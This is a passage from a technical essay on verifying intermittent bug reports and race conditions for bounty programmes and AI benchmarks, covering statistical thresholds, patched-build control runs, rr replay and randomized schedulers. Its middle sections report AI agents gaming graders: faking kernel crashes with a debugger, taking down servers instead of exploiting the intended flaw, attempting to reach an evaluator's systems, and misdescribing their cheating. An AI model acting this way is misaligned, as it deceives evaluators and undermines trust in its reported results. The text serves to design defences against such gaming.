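Kernels are nearer the last column, because the judge usually has to restart a virtual machine after each crash. SEFCOM's *K(H)eaps*, the code and data behind the study by Zeng and colleagues, gives a time of four to six days for 5,000 runs of a single bug on a 48-core machine. At that pace, 20 runs would occupy the whole machine for about half an hour. That is manageable for a company that receives a few exploits a week, but it would not be feasible for a volunteer with a laptop and several reports a day.

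Submitters can do some of the testing themselves or help pay for it. Pwn2Own contestants travel to the contest at their own risk and have to bring a working exploit, so much of the testing happens before judging starts. An online programme could instead ask for a deposit that covers the machine time and return it if the submission passes. Deposits would keep out some honest researchers with little money and do little to deter an AI company with a large budget.

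Another possibility is to let the finder state *p* and fit the test to that claim. Someone who claims a crash in one of every five runs gets the short sequential test described above, while someone who claims one in a hundred gets a much longer test and pays for the extra runs. Exaggerating the rate doesn't help the finder, because if the true rate is 0.05 and he claims 0.2 to save money, the short test will probably reject the submission. Understating the rate is safe, but he then pays for a longer test. The finder therefore has a reason to measure *p* properly on his own machines before submitting.

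The judge should also spend money in stages. One or two runs are enough to find out whether the proof builds and starts, and a quick comparison of the claim with the code will rule out some of the remaining submissions. Only submissions that pass both checks should get a long series of runs.

### A thousand submissions

A small error rate per submission can add up over many submissions. If a bug is accepted after two crashes in 20 runs, a worthless submission has a 1.7% chance of acceptance, but a finder who sends in 41 different ones has an even chance of getting at least one accepted. If the rule requires only one crash in 20 runs, four worthless submissions are enough for an even chance.

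What matters to the people who read the accepted reports is how many of them are real, and this depends on how many of the submissions were. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 submissions. Real bugs all have *p* = 0.2, and the rest crash by accident on 1% of runs. The two cases in the table use the shares of genuine vulnerabilities that curl saw in 2025 and in early 2026, about 5% and 15%:

| Rule | Accepted if 50 of 1,000 are real | Share real | Accepted if 150 of 1,000 are real | Share real |
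|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crash in 20 runs | 49 real, 173 false | 22% | 148 real, 155 false | 49% |
| 2 crashes in 20 runs | 47 real, 16 false | 74% | 140 real, 14 false | 91% |
| 3 crashes in 20 runs | 40 real, 1 false | 98% | 119 real, 1 false | 99% |
| Sequential test | 45 real, 4 false | 91% | 136 real, 4 false | 97% |

The single-crash rule accepted nearly every real race, but it would also send maintainers a large number of false reports. The sequential test does much better, and it needs only about 12,700 runs for the thousand submissions in the first case, where a judge who always runs each submission 20 times would need 20,000.

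A judge can lower the false-acceptance rate by doing more runs and requiring more crashes. Requiring four crashes in 32 runs accepts 91% of the real races, almost as many as requiring two in 20. It accepts only about 0.03% of the worthless submissions, which cuts false acceptances by a factor of nearly 60, to about three in 10,000 worthless submissions.

The same choice matters in training, where the number of attempts is large from the start. Suppose that, of the roughly 1,000 cybersecurity attempts in each step of MiMo's training, a quarter were sound proofs of races with *p* = 0.2 and the rest were worthless. Requiring one crash in 20 runs would reward 247 sound attempts and 137 worthless ones. Requiring four in 32 would reward slightly fewer sound attempts, 227, but usually no worthless ones, which would make the training signal much cleaner. The laboratory would have to do 32,000 runs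 at every step, or somewhat fewer if it stopped each series early.

Some programmes have limited the number of submissions instead. Google's bounty programme for its open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The freeze excludes valid reports as well as invalid ones. Google promises an update in early 2027.

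Live contests reach their limit much sooner. Pwn2Own's Berlin event paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown vulnerabilities (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026) and ran out of slots for the first time in the contest's 19 years (Hackread, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts*, 2026). The Zero Day Initiative capped registrations for the October contest at 80, with at most five per contestant. At up to half an hour each, 80 entries could take up to 40 hours, not counting device setup.

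The October rules also required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative's bounty programme, with exceptions for up to ten who had not. This disadvantages newcomers, but screening contestants makes the results of every later test more reliable. If half of the submissions were real, 98% of the reports accepted under the rule of two crashes in 20 runs would be genuine. An AI system could build a record in the same way, starting with a small allowance of test runs that grew as the judge confirmed its findings.

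All these calculations treat *q* as a fixed property of the test machines. But a finder who learns to make a program crash for unrelated reasons can raise *q* at will, and can then easily produce even four crashes in 32 runs.

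## Spurious intermittent failures made to win credit

A threshold such as two crashes in 20 runs measures how often a program fails but doesn't identify the cause. A worthless submission that fails by accident on one run in a hundred passes 1.7% of the time. If its finder can raise the background failure rate *q* to 0.2, it passes 93.1% of the time, as often as a real race with *p* = 0.2. More runs will not distinguish the two.

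The same trick can beat a strict rule if the finder can make the program fail on every run, but a failure that happens every time is easier to investigate. The judge can run the proof once on a patched build, and if the program still fails, the patched bug was not the cause. One run is weak evidence about an intermittent failure, and if the proof doesn't trigger the bug, the finder can always reply that the bug is rare. Tolerant rules also let in cruder fakes. A fake that crashes a program on half of all runs has a 3% chance of producing five crashes in five runs, but is almost certain to produce at least two in 20.

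Faking a failure could save a finder most of the work, because an unrelated crash that satisfied the judge would replace verifying the suspected bug. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analysed 300 bug hunts by a Qwen language model. Verifying a suspected bug took 11.1 times as much of the model's time as forming the suspicion, and the model abandoned 63% of the verifications it started.

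### Where spurious failures come from

Spurious failures have five main sources:

| Source | How it can resemble an intermittent bug | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted memory or time | The program stops only when the machine runs short, which depends on what else is running | Repeat with more memory and a longer time limit |
| A fault in the harness | The harness mishandles some inputs, or leaves data behind that upsets a later run | See whether the failing code belongs to the harness |
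| The proof program itself | The program that delivers the attack crashes while its target keeps running | Check which program failed |
| Contrived settings | An option that nobody uses makes the target unstable | Repeat with the vendor's settings |
| Interference with the test machine | The submission alters the target, the monitoring tools or the record of the run | Repeat on a fresh machine |

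These checks can miss real bugs. Some bugs are in the code that handles a memory shortage, so extra memory would hide them. Running out of memory can also be the vulnerability. A server has a flaw if one small request uses up all its memory, but failing when flooded with requests doesn't show a flaw, because any server will fail with enough traffic.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found that GPT-4o had passed a test without using the intended flaw. The task was to use a known flaw to send a web server into an endless loop with a specially formatted request. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. The model passed because the scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

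### Accident, indifference and intent

The judge receives much the same proof whether the finder is honest, careless or dishonest. An honest finder may mistake a memory shortage for the race condition it was looking for. A careless one may notice that the crash is in the wrong function and submit it anyway, because the judge accepts any crash. A dishonest one makes the program fail in order to win credit.

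A finder that hasn't proved the bug gets no credit, whatever it intended. NIST takes the same view of evaluations in general, treating a result as invalid if it violates what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of the model's intent. Intent matters when the judge decides whether to punish the finder, and the judge then needs more evidence than the crash.

Some of that evidence may be in the proof. Randomness alone is not suspicious, because proofs of races often include random delays to search for the right moment. Code that uses up the machine's memory is much harder to explain when the bug has nothing to do with memory shortages.

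An AI agent also leaves a record of its work, which a judge can read if the operator supplies it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the ways coding agents game their graders and the evidence that would reveal each. The sign of one, "evaluator-aware patching", is that the agent keeps or changes code because of how it expects the grader to behave, without any reason from its own debugging. The equivalent in bug hunting would be an agent that saw its proof also crash a patched build, and then worked on the crash rate instead of looking for the cause.

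Some false claims are only careless. *FrogNano* (2026) describes detectors for cheating by a coding agent. If the agent says its tests passed but the record contains no passing run, the detectors report this without counting it as cheating. A finder who writes "crashes on about 20% of runs" without having measured the rate deserves the same treatment, but it should count as cheating if the finder measured 20% on both builds and mentioned only one of them.

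Asking the model what it did is unreliable. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, models that had tried to cheat described the action as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating at all. A judge therefore can't take silence as evidence of an accident. (AISI itself uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.)

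### What agents have done to their graders

The closest documented case to a faked race comes from K-REPRO, the system in which AI agents tried to prove 100 known Linux kernel bugs. Pu and colleagues found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to produce an artificial crash, either by changing the kernel's memory or by calling kernel functions directly. They classed this as cheating, counted the attempts as failures, and added rules to their scoring script to detect it in other runs. They do not describe any of the four crashes as intermittent, and the agents had no reason to make them so because one crash was enough.

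Clear instructions may prevent some of this. In later experiments, Pu and colleagues told the agents not to use certain tools, then audited the records and found that the agents had complied. This result is only mildly reassuring because it comes from one family of models on one kind of task.

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web software, usually by taking down the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On the other two benchmarks they examined, no form of cheating they found accounted for more than 0.3% of the logs. The cheating on CVE-Bench was concentrated in a few of its 15 tasks, where several models had found the same loophole, which suggests that the design of those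 tasks had a lot to do with the cheating.

In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe similar loopholes in the benchmark's public version. One task required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, and agents did so themselves. Another check passed if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it. When Zhu and colleagues changed the checks to require that each effect had its intended cause, agents' success rates fell by up to 10% for the first kind of task and up to 32.5% for the second. The grader also had a race condition, so the result could depend on whether the application or the evaluator started first. They fixed this too, and do not report that any agent had exploited it.

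Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. AISI used an automated monitor to review attempts at its hacking tasks and found that every model it tested had tried to cheat on some of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a rate of about 14% for GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this attempt set off a security alert.

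NIST mentions an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built unsolvable versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. An agent that must prove a race condition it cannot trigger is in nearly the same position. If agents begin to fake intermittent failures, the fakes are likely to appear among reports of the races that are hardest to trigger.

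How a judge treats such cases can matter more than anything else about the score. In June 2026, METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR calculated the result in three ways:

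| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the doubtful attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. A bug-hunting benchmark that dropped every disputed crash might also lose most of its race conditions, since crashes from races are the ones people are most likely to dispute.

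No published case appears to document an agent deliberately making a failure intermittent to win credit. Most judges have required either a single crash or a repeatable one, so agents have had little to gain from doing this. But the evidence that agents exploit loose graders is strong enough that anyone who introduces a frequency threshold should expect some agents to try it.

### Running the proof on a patched build

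The best general defence is a control run, in which the judge runs the same proof on a build without the claimed bug. Most spurious failures will appear there too.

Take a proof that crashed the vulnerable build on four of 20 runs and the patched build on none of 20. The bug looks like the cause, but all four crashes might have fallen on one side by luck. Fisher's exact test measures how likely that is. If the patch makes no difference, and four crashes were going to occur somewhere among the 40 runs, the first has a 20/40 chance of falling on the vulnerable build. That leaves 19 of the other 39 runs for the second crash, and so on:

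(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) = 0.053

This is the one-sided p-value (unrelated to the reproduction rate *p*), and it is just above the customary limit of 0.05. Eight crashes in 40 runs against none in 40 are the same proportions, but all eight crashes would have to fall in the first set by chance. The probability of that is the product of eight factors, from 40/80 down to 33/73, which is about 0.003.

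Twenty runs on each build are too few for a race with *p* = 0.2. If the patched build never crashes and the judge requires a p-value below 0.05, the race passes this often:

| Runs on each build | Crashes needed on the vulnerable build | Chance that the race passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 37% |
| 30 | 5 | 74% |
| 40 | 5 | 92% |

A fake that crashes both builds on 20% of runs will pass at most 5% of the time, whichever row the judge chooses.

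The judge can save runs by comparing the two builds only for submissions that have already passed a threshold. Of 1,000 submissions, 50 were real races, and the rule of two crashes in 20 runs accepted 47 of them along with 16 accidents. Forty new runs on each build for those 63 submissions would add about 5,000 runs to the original 20,000 and leave about 43 races and practically none of the accidents. The judge should use new runs because these submissions were selected for crashing in the first 20, so counting those runs again would bias the comparison.

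The judge should also alternate between the builds on the same machine. If all the runs of the vulnerable build come at a busy time of day, a failure that depends on load will look like the bug. Testing the equipment is also worthwhile. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repairs to live systems, required that for each task a known good repair pass and doing nothing fail. The judge could run an empty proof a few hundred times to measure the accidental part of *q*, and run a proof of a known race to confirm that the machine can reproduce one.

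A difference in results between the builds shows that something in the patch matters, but it may not be the fix for the claimed fault. The patch might repair two bugs, or change the timing enough to hide another. A dishonest proof program could also detect which build it is running on and fail only on the vulnerable one. The judge can make detection harder by giving both builds the same version number and using a patch that changes only the fault. A plain input file is harder to rig than a program because it can act only through the code under test.

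### Fourteen clean runs

Maintainers also make control runs to find out whether a repair worked. If a patch does nothing, a proof with *p* = 0.2 has a 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> chance of *n* clean runs in a row, which is 5.5% for 13 runs and 4.4% for 14. Fourteen is therefore the smallest number of clean runs that gives 95% confidence in the repair, meaning that a useless patch would pass less than 5% of the time.

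For rarer bugs, the number of runs is roughly 3 divided by *p*. It is 59 at *p* = 0.05, 299 at *p* = 0.01, and about 7,500 for the session race under AddressSanitizer, where *p* = 0.0004.

How far a maintainer can trust those runs depends on where the patch came from. If half of the patches a maintainer receives do nothing, about 4% of those that pass 14 runs will be useless, but if nine in ten do nothing, 28% of those that pass will be.

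The maintainer also has to know *p*, and four crashes in 20 runs give a rough estimate of it. A proof with a true rate of only 7% would crash at least four times in 20 runs about 5% of the time. At 7%, 95% confidence takes 42 clean runs, so a cautious maintainer will do that many.

Clean runs are least likely to expose a bad patch when it narrows a race window without closing it. A patch that cuts the per-run failure probability *p* from 0.2 to 0.02 passes 14 runs about 75% of the time. Heelan's first idea for fixing the Kerberos bug was a patch of this kind, so someone should always read a patch for a race as well as test it.

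### Matching the crash to the claim

K-REPRO's script accepted any kernel crash, so Pu and colleagues had to check the causes by hand. Where causes can be matched automatically, doing so removes a lot of false credit, as the changes to CVE-Bench showed. It also takes little extra work, because the judge already has the sanitizer's report.

Counting only crashes that match a report named in advance makes it harder for honest finders of races to get credit. Suppose a race crashes the program with probability *p* = 0.2 per run, and half of the crashes occur at the bad write while half occur later, in an unrelated function that used the damaged data. If a judge counts only the first kind, the effective rate is 0.1, and the chance of at least two matching crashes in 20 runs falls from 93% to 61%. A sanitizer reduces this loss by stopping the program at the bad write. Listing several acceptable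 reports in advance also helps, but a list that covers every possible crash can't distinguish the claimed bug from any other.

A language model can do some of the matching that a simple script can't. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.1 reads each test and its run log, then decides whether the test triggered the vulnerability as expected. The model also gives its confidence and an explanation, which helped the researchers inspect the results by hand. For a race, the explanation should name the two operations that collided. It is safer to give the model a log from the judge's own machine than the finder's written account.

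### Machines the finder cannot touch

Matching against a log is worthless if the finder can write that log. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes this weakness in SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair. The benchmark ran its tests in a container that the agent's patch could modify, and accepted the results. Before running them, it restored the known test files but left any files the patch had added, and one of those could change the reported results.

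CAISI's logs contain examples of separation working well. Some models edited a local copy of the program they were attacking, apparently to weaken the real one. This never succeeded, because the real one ran on another machine. Edits to test files on SWE-bench also failed, because the grader restored the files before scoring.

The finder should be free to use any tools while searching for a bug, but the judge should then replay the finished proof on a fresh machine without them. This would have exposed the four fakes in K-REPRO, because a crash made with a debugger does not recur without one. It would hardly affect honest agents, since K-REPRO's agents did about as well without a debugger even during the search.

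Bugs that need accumulated state, such as the systemd bug that appeared only on the second execution, are harder to reproduce on a fresh machine. If the judge resets everything before each run, a bug that needs a week of uptime will never appear. The finder should be able to specify a warm-up, such as an hour of ordinary traffic, which the judge then generates. Remote access to the finder's own rare hardware cannot meet the fresh-machine standard, so results from such a machine deserve less credit until someone repeats them elsewhere.

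The judge also needs a record that survives the crash. *Incident-Arena* fails the task when evidence is missing or malformed, so an agent can't gain by destroying it. But a kernel that crashes may lose its own log through no fault of the finder. Recording the console from outside the virtual machine spares the judge from choosing between trusting an incomplete log and rejecting a real bug.

### Budgets and charges

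Fixing the number of runs in advance stops a finder from asking for more until one passes by luck. Fu and colleagues set their retry policy before the evaluation began. They repeated a trial if the benchmark's own equipment had failed, but counted an agent's timeouts and bad repairs as results. Honest finders lose little under a fixed limit, apart from an occasional unlucky series of runs. The limit does not prevent a raised *q*, since a fake that fails on one run in five needs no extra runs.

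A penalty for failed submissions can deter fakes only if some other check catches them. If an accepted bug earns one credit and a rejected one loses *c* credits, a finder whose chance of acceptance is *a* gains on average from submitting when *a* is greater than *c*(1 − *a*). When a frequency threshold is the only check, a finder submitting a fake with *a* = 0.93 gains on average unless the penalty exceeds 13 credits, which would deter nearly everyone from submitting. Once a control test has cut the fake's chance of acceptance to 5%, a penalty of 0.06 credits is enough.

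A real race with *p* = 0.05 also passes the test with 40 runs on each build only about 5% of the time, so the same small charge would deter its honest finder. The AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy penalty has this fault because it treats a real bug that did not appear the same as an invented one.

A fairer charge would depend on what the runs showed. If the program never failed, the finder might owe only the cost of the machine time. If it failed just as often on the patched build, or the crash came from the proof program, the judge has positive evidence of a spurious failure and can charge more. Honest finders could avoid most of the larger charges by making control runs before they submit.

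### Audits and what they can teach a model

Some cases need human review. In its rules for the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA acknowledged that the scoring might contain loopholes and said that exploiting them without addressing vulnerabilities was against the spirit of the competition. The organisers could add human review after the round, and a team that tampered with the organisers' systems faced disqualification. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, which it says delays the results.

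Auditing a sample of accepted proofs may be enough to deter faking if the penalty is large. If auditors examine one in ten proofs and always recognise a fake, a faker will on average keep one credit for each of nine fakes and be penalised for the tenth. Faking then loses credit overall if the penalty is more than nine credits. If the auditors recognise only half of the fakes they examine, the penalty has to be more than 19 credits.

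Penalties of that size can do serious harm to an honest finder if the auditor makes a mistake. A race that crashes in an unrelated function can look like a fake to a tired auditor, so the finder needs a right of appeal, and the judge should reserve the penalty for cases with evidence of intent. An audit also requires the finder to hand over working records, which may reveal methods a security company would rather keep private. A person working alone may have no such records.

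METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. If a laboratory penalised every fake crash that its auditors found in the reasoning during training, the model might keep faking crashes but stop writing about it. It would be safer to use control runs and crash reports to decide when to withhold the reward, and to use the transcripts only to measure how often the model cheats.

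### When nobody has patched the bug

Benchmarks of old bugs come with a fixed build, but a bounty programme mostly receives new bugs and has nothing to compare them with.

The finder can supply a patch, which provides a control build on the first day. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA gave a bonus for a correct bundle of proof and patch, and deducted the same amount if the pairing was wrong. But a finder who supplies the patch controls both sides of the comparison, and a dishonest one could write a patch that only disables the fake failure. The organisers banned patches that avoided detection by a sanitizer, and gave removing every call that frees memory as an example of an unacceptable fix for a double free. Someone judging a race should want a patch that closes the claimed window and changes as little else as possible. For the session race, that patch would put the same lock around A's lookup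 and write and B's removal and freeing.

The judge can also change the proof instead of the program. The session race requires a logout, so a proof that sends the same requests without logging out should never trigger it. If the program crashes on 20% of runs with or without the logout, the logout is not the cause. Running each version forty times gives a 92% chance of a clear result, the same as comparing two builds. An honest finder can prepare the second version in minutes. This test catches accidents and crude fakes, though a careful cheat could tie the false crash to the logout.

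A release from before the mistake entered the code could also serve as a control, but a poor one if the mistake is old. The XFS race dates from 2017, and a kernel from 2016 differs from a current one in so many ways that a series of runs without failures would prove little.

If doubt remains, the judge can give part of the credit at once and the rest when the maintainers' own patch stops the failures. The finder does not write that patch, so it is a much better control than the patch in the finder's bundle. Maintainers can take months to fix some bugs, and the delay is hardest on people who live on bounties. The first payment should therefore be large enough to make an honest report worthwhile, and the judge should set a date after which the maintainers' silence no longer delays the rest.

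## Turning an intermittent bug into a repeatable proof

Many of these disputes go away if the finder can make the proof trigger the bug every time. The shuffle bug crashes on 3% of seeds, but it crashes on every run if the finder supplies one of those seeds. Thread timing has no seed on an ordinary computer, but software can record or control it. A proof that used to crash once in thousands of runs may then satisfy even a strict judge.

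### Recording one failure

A free tool called rr, which began at Mozilla as a way to debug Firefox, records one run of a program and repeats it exactly. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr saves only the information that rerunning the program would not reproduce, mainly data returned by the operating system, such as the contents of a file, and the exact points where one thread stopped and another started. To identify those points, rr counts the program's conditional branches (instructions that choose between two paths) and saves the processor's registers.

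During replay, rr puts the recorded data into the program's memory at the right moment instead of opening the file again, and it switches threads where they switched before. Memory addresses are also the same, so crashes that depend on memory layout recur, as do those that depend on timing.

For the session race, the judge would run the proof under rr until it crashed once and keep that recording. Every replay will then crash, but the replays all repeat one observation, so they don't show how often the bug occurs. A spurious failure would also replay exactly. The recording is valuable because a developer can use it to find the cause, stepping backwards from the crash to the bad write and seeing which thread freed the memory. If the program had run out of memory instead, the recording would show that.

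A recording can't serve as a control run. The patched program executes different instructions, so the recorded switching points no longer fit it.

Recording slows a program more when the program does more in parallel, because rr runs only one thread at a time. Recording a set of Firefox tests took 1.49 times as long as running them normally, while recording a large parallel software build took 7.85 times as long. The Firefox recording used less than a megabyte of storage per second.

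The judge should make the recording rather than accept the finder's. In 2017, rr barely supported moving recordings between machines. O'Callahan and colleagues designed rr for honest programs and warn that a malicious one could subvert it, so the judge should also run it on a disposable virtual machine. Because rr records only ordinary programs, not the kernel, a kernel race requires recording a whole virtual machine, which is more cumbersome. VMware once offered this in one product but later dropped it.

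### Delays and chaos mode

Recording helps only if the bug appears while rr is running, and rr can prevent that by running one thread at a time. O'Callahan (2016), in *Introducing rr Chaos Mode*, describes a Firefox test that had failed a few times on Android and nowhere else. Thousands of runs under rr did not reproduce the failure. But he already understood the bug, and he found he could trigger it reliably on desktop Linux by making one thread sleep for a second at the right point.

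Anyone who knows where a race window is can insert a delay like this. In the session race, the finder would add a pause between thread A's lookup and its write, rebuild the server and run the proof. If the logout comes at a random moment in a ten-millisecond period, a five-millisecond pause means it falls inside the window on about half of runs, instead of one in 2,500. This shows that the harmful order leads to a bad write, but not how often that order occurs without the pause. The judge is also no longer testing the program that people use.

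The same pause reduces the number of runs needed to check a patch. With a failure rate of one half, five clean runs give 95% confidence that the patch had an effect, while the original proof needed about 7,500. However, the pause has to stay inside the old window, and a patch that only moves the window elsewhere could still pass.

Chaos mode, which O'Callahan added to rr, inserts delays without needing the bug's location. It gives each thread a one-in-ten chance of low priority and reassigns priorities periodically. During random intervals of up to a few seconds, it does not run low-priority threads, even when no other thread has work to do. These intervals take up at most a fifth of the run. Chaos mode reproduced the Android bug in several runs out of a thousand. In *Using rr chaos mode to find intermittent bugs*, O'Callahan (2016) points out that rr did this on desktop Linux, so a failure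 that seems specific to one kind of machine may be caused by scheduling. A brief pause at exactly the right moment can trigger other bugs. For these, O'Callahan (2016), in *Deeper Into Chaos*, recommends very short, very frequent delays.

Max Hirschhorn of the database company MongoDB tried rr on 18 intermittent test failures. Developers had already made 13 of them repeatable by studying the code and inserting pauses through trial and error. According to O'Callahan (2019), in *Experimental Data On Reproducing Intermittent MongoDB Test Failures With rr Chaos Mode*, chaos mode reproduced nine of those 13 and none of the other five. The results for some of the failures, in 1,000 runs of each kind, show how much it can help:

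| Failure | With chaos mode | With ordinary rr | Without rr |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF-7588 | 193 | 96 | 54 |
| BF-10932 | 191 | 0 | 0 |
| BF-10742 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| BF-9958 | 71 | 2 | 0 |
| BF-6346 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A judge using chaos mode could expect to record BF-10932 in about five runs. O'Callahan has an interest in rr's success, but Hirschhorn ran the experiment independently.

### Sending the thread order with the input

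A finder can also include in the proof the order in which the threads ran. This requires a controlled scheduler, a program that decides which thread runs next. The scheduler adds a stopping point before each access to shared memory and each use of a lock. When a thread reaches a stopping point, the scheduler either lets it continue or runs another thread, and records its choice.

For the session race, the scheduler would let thread A look up the session's address, pause A while thread B removes the session and frees its memory, and then let A write to that address. With AddressSanitizer on, the program should report a use-after-free every time.

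A complete list of decisions may have thousands of entries, and a small change to the program can make it useless. The finder can often replace it with a few ordering rules. Two are enough here: A must look up the address before B removes the session, and B must free the memory before A writes.

Unlike a recording, these rules work on a patched build. If the patch adds a lock around A's two steps, B has to wait until A has finished, so the scheduler cannot satisfy both rules. A judge can then see that the patch prevents the harmful order, which is much better evidence than a series of clean runs.

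### The odds of hitting an unknown order

Somebody who doesn't know which thread order triggers the bug has to search for it. Choosing a thread at random at every step works badly. If a bug appears only when one of two threads runs for twenty steps before the other starts, the chance of choosing that thread twenty times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, use far fewer random choices. Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing, relies on the depth of a bug, *d*, which is the smallest number of ordering rules that is sure to trigger it. The session race has depth 2. For a program with at most *n* threads and *k* steps in total, each run goes as follows:

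1. Give the threads different priorities in random order.
2. Choose *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random as change points.
3. Always run the highest-priority thread that is able to run.
4. When a thread reaches a change point, lower its priority below all the starting priorities.

Suppose a program has two threads, A and B, whose only activity is the session race. The method finds the race if A starts with the higher priority and the change point falls just after A's lookup. A then drops to the lowest priority, B removes and frees the session, and A resumes and makes its bad write. The first condition has probability 1/2 and the second has probability 1/*k*, so both hold with probability 1/(2*k*).

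With more threads, a third one might hold a lock that the others need and upset the order. The general proof avoids this by requiring one particular thread to start with the lowest priority, which has probability 1/*n*. Each of the remaining *d* − 1 rules needs a change point at one particular step, with probability 1/*k*. The choices are independent, so the chance of finding the bug in one run is at least

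1/*n* × (1/*k*)<sup>*d*−1</sup> = 1/(*n k*<sup>*d*−1</sup>).

For *n* = 2, *k* = 1,000 and *d* = 2, this is 1/(2 × 1,000) = 0.0005, or one run in 2,000. The figure changes quickly with depth:

| Depth of the bug | Minimum chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 million | About 6 million |

The guarantee assumes that the input can trigger the bug and that *n* and *k* are not underestimates. To keep *k* small, Burckhardt and colleagues counted only the steps where threads can affect one another, such as taking a lock. They then measured how often the method found known bugs in a million runs of each program, and compared it with conventional testing under heavy load:

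| Program | Bug depth | Heavy load | Guaranteed minimum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT (numerical benchmark) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| PBZIP2 (file compression) | 2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.701 |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Dryad (data processing) | 2 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.164 |

The measured rates are often much higher than the guaranteed minimum because there may be many chances to trigger the same bug in a program. In one program, however, the rate was 0.4916, slightly below the guaranteed 0.5. The scheduler sometimes has to depart from the method so that a thread waiting in a loop does not stall the program forever.

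The Dryad bug appeared in 16% of runs under a controlled scheduler but never in a million runs under heavy load. A reproduction rate measured under such a scheduler is therefore very weak evidence of how often users will encounter the bug, so the finder should name the scheduler as part of the environment.

The same random seed always produces the same thread order. After a run fails, the finder can submit the seed with the input, and the judge needs only one run to see the failure. The tool worked on unmodified x86 programs, including Firefox and Internet Explorer, and slowed them by a factor of two to three.

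### Starting from a saved machine

A snapshot saves the memory, processor state and disk of a virtual machine, so every run can start from the same point. K-REPRO started its virtual machines from snapshots, which Pu and colleagues say reduces the differences between runs.

Snapshots work best for bugs that depend on memory layout or long use. Suppose an overflow does visible damage only when a certain object is next to the buffer, which happens in three of twenty start-ups. If the finder saves the machine's state after one of those three, the proof will probably work every time from that snapshot. A snapshot helps much less with the session race, because the threads can still run in a different order after the machine resumes.

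A finder who submits a snapshot of a machine could have changed anything on it before saving it. It is safer for the judge to save snapshots of twenty freshly started machines and run the proof several times from each. If the bug appears in every run from three of them and never in runs from the others, it affects roughly 15% of start-ups, a rate that a single favourable snapshot would hide. The judge needs enough disk space for twenty machines and, for a bug that takes a week to develop, a week of running time.

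### Conflicts without a crash

Race detectors can report a data race even when the harmful order never occurs. A data race happens when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them changes it, and nothing in the program determines which goes first.

ThreadSanitizer, a race detector for ordinary programs, records recent memory accesses and the locks that threads acquire and release. It reports two conflicting accesses if the locks do not guarantee their order. Suppose the session server has a lock for its table but not for the sessions themselves. If A finishes writing a millisecond before B frees the memory, AddressSanitizer finds no error, but ThreadSanitizer can still detect that nothing forced B to wait. A bug that causes a bad write once in 2,500 runs may therefore produce a race report on almost every run with both a request and a logout.

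KCSAN, which does a similar job in the Linux kernel, checks a sample of memory accesses. It briefly pauses a thread at a sampled access and checks whether another thread uses the same memory. This catches the conflict as it happens, so KCSAN relies less on working out how the threads coordinate. It misses any conflict outside the sample, so its reports may also be intermittent.

ThreadSanitizer can raise a false alarm when threads coordinate in a way it does not recognise, for example through a library that the developer built without it. Many genuine data races are also harmless, at least for security. If two threads add one to a visitor counter at the same time, the program may lose a visitor. (Developers should still be wary of such races in C and C++, because the compiler may assume that a program has none and rearrange the code accordingly.)

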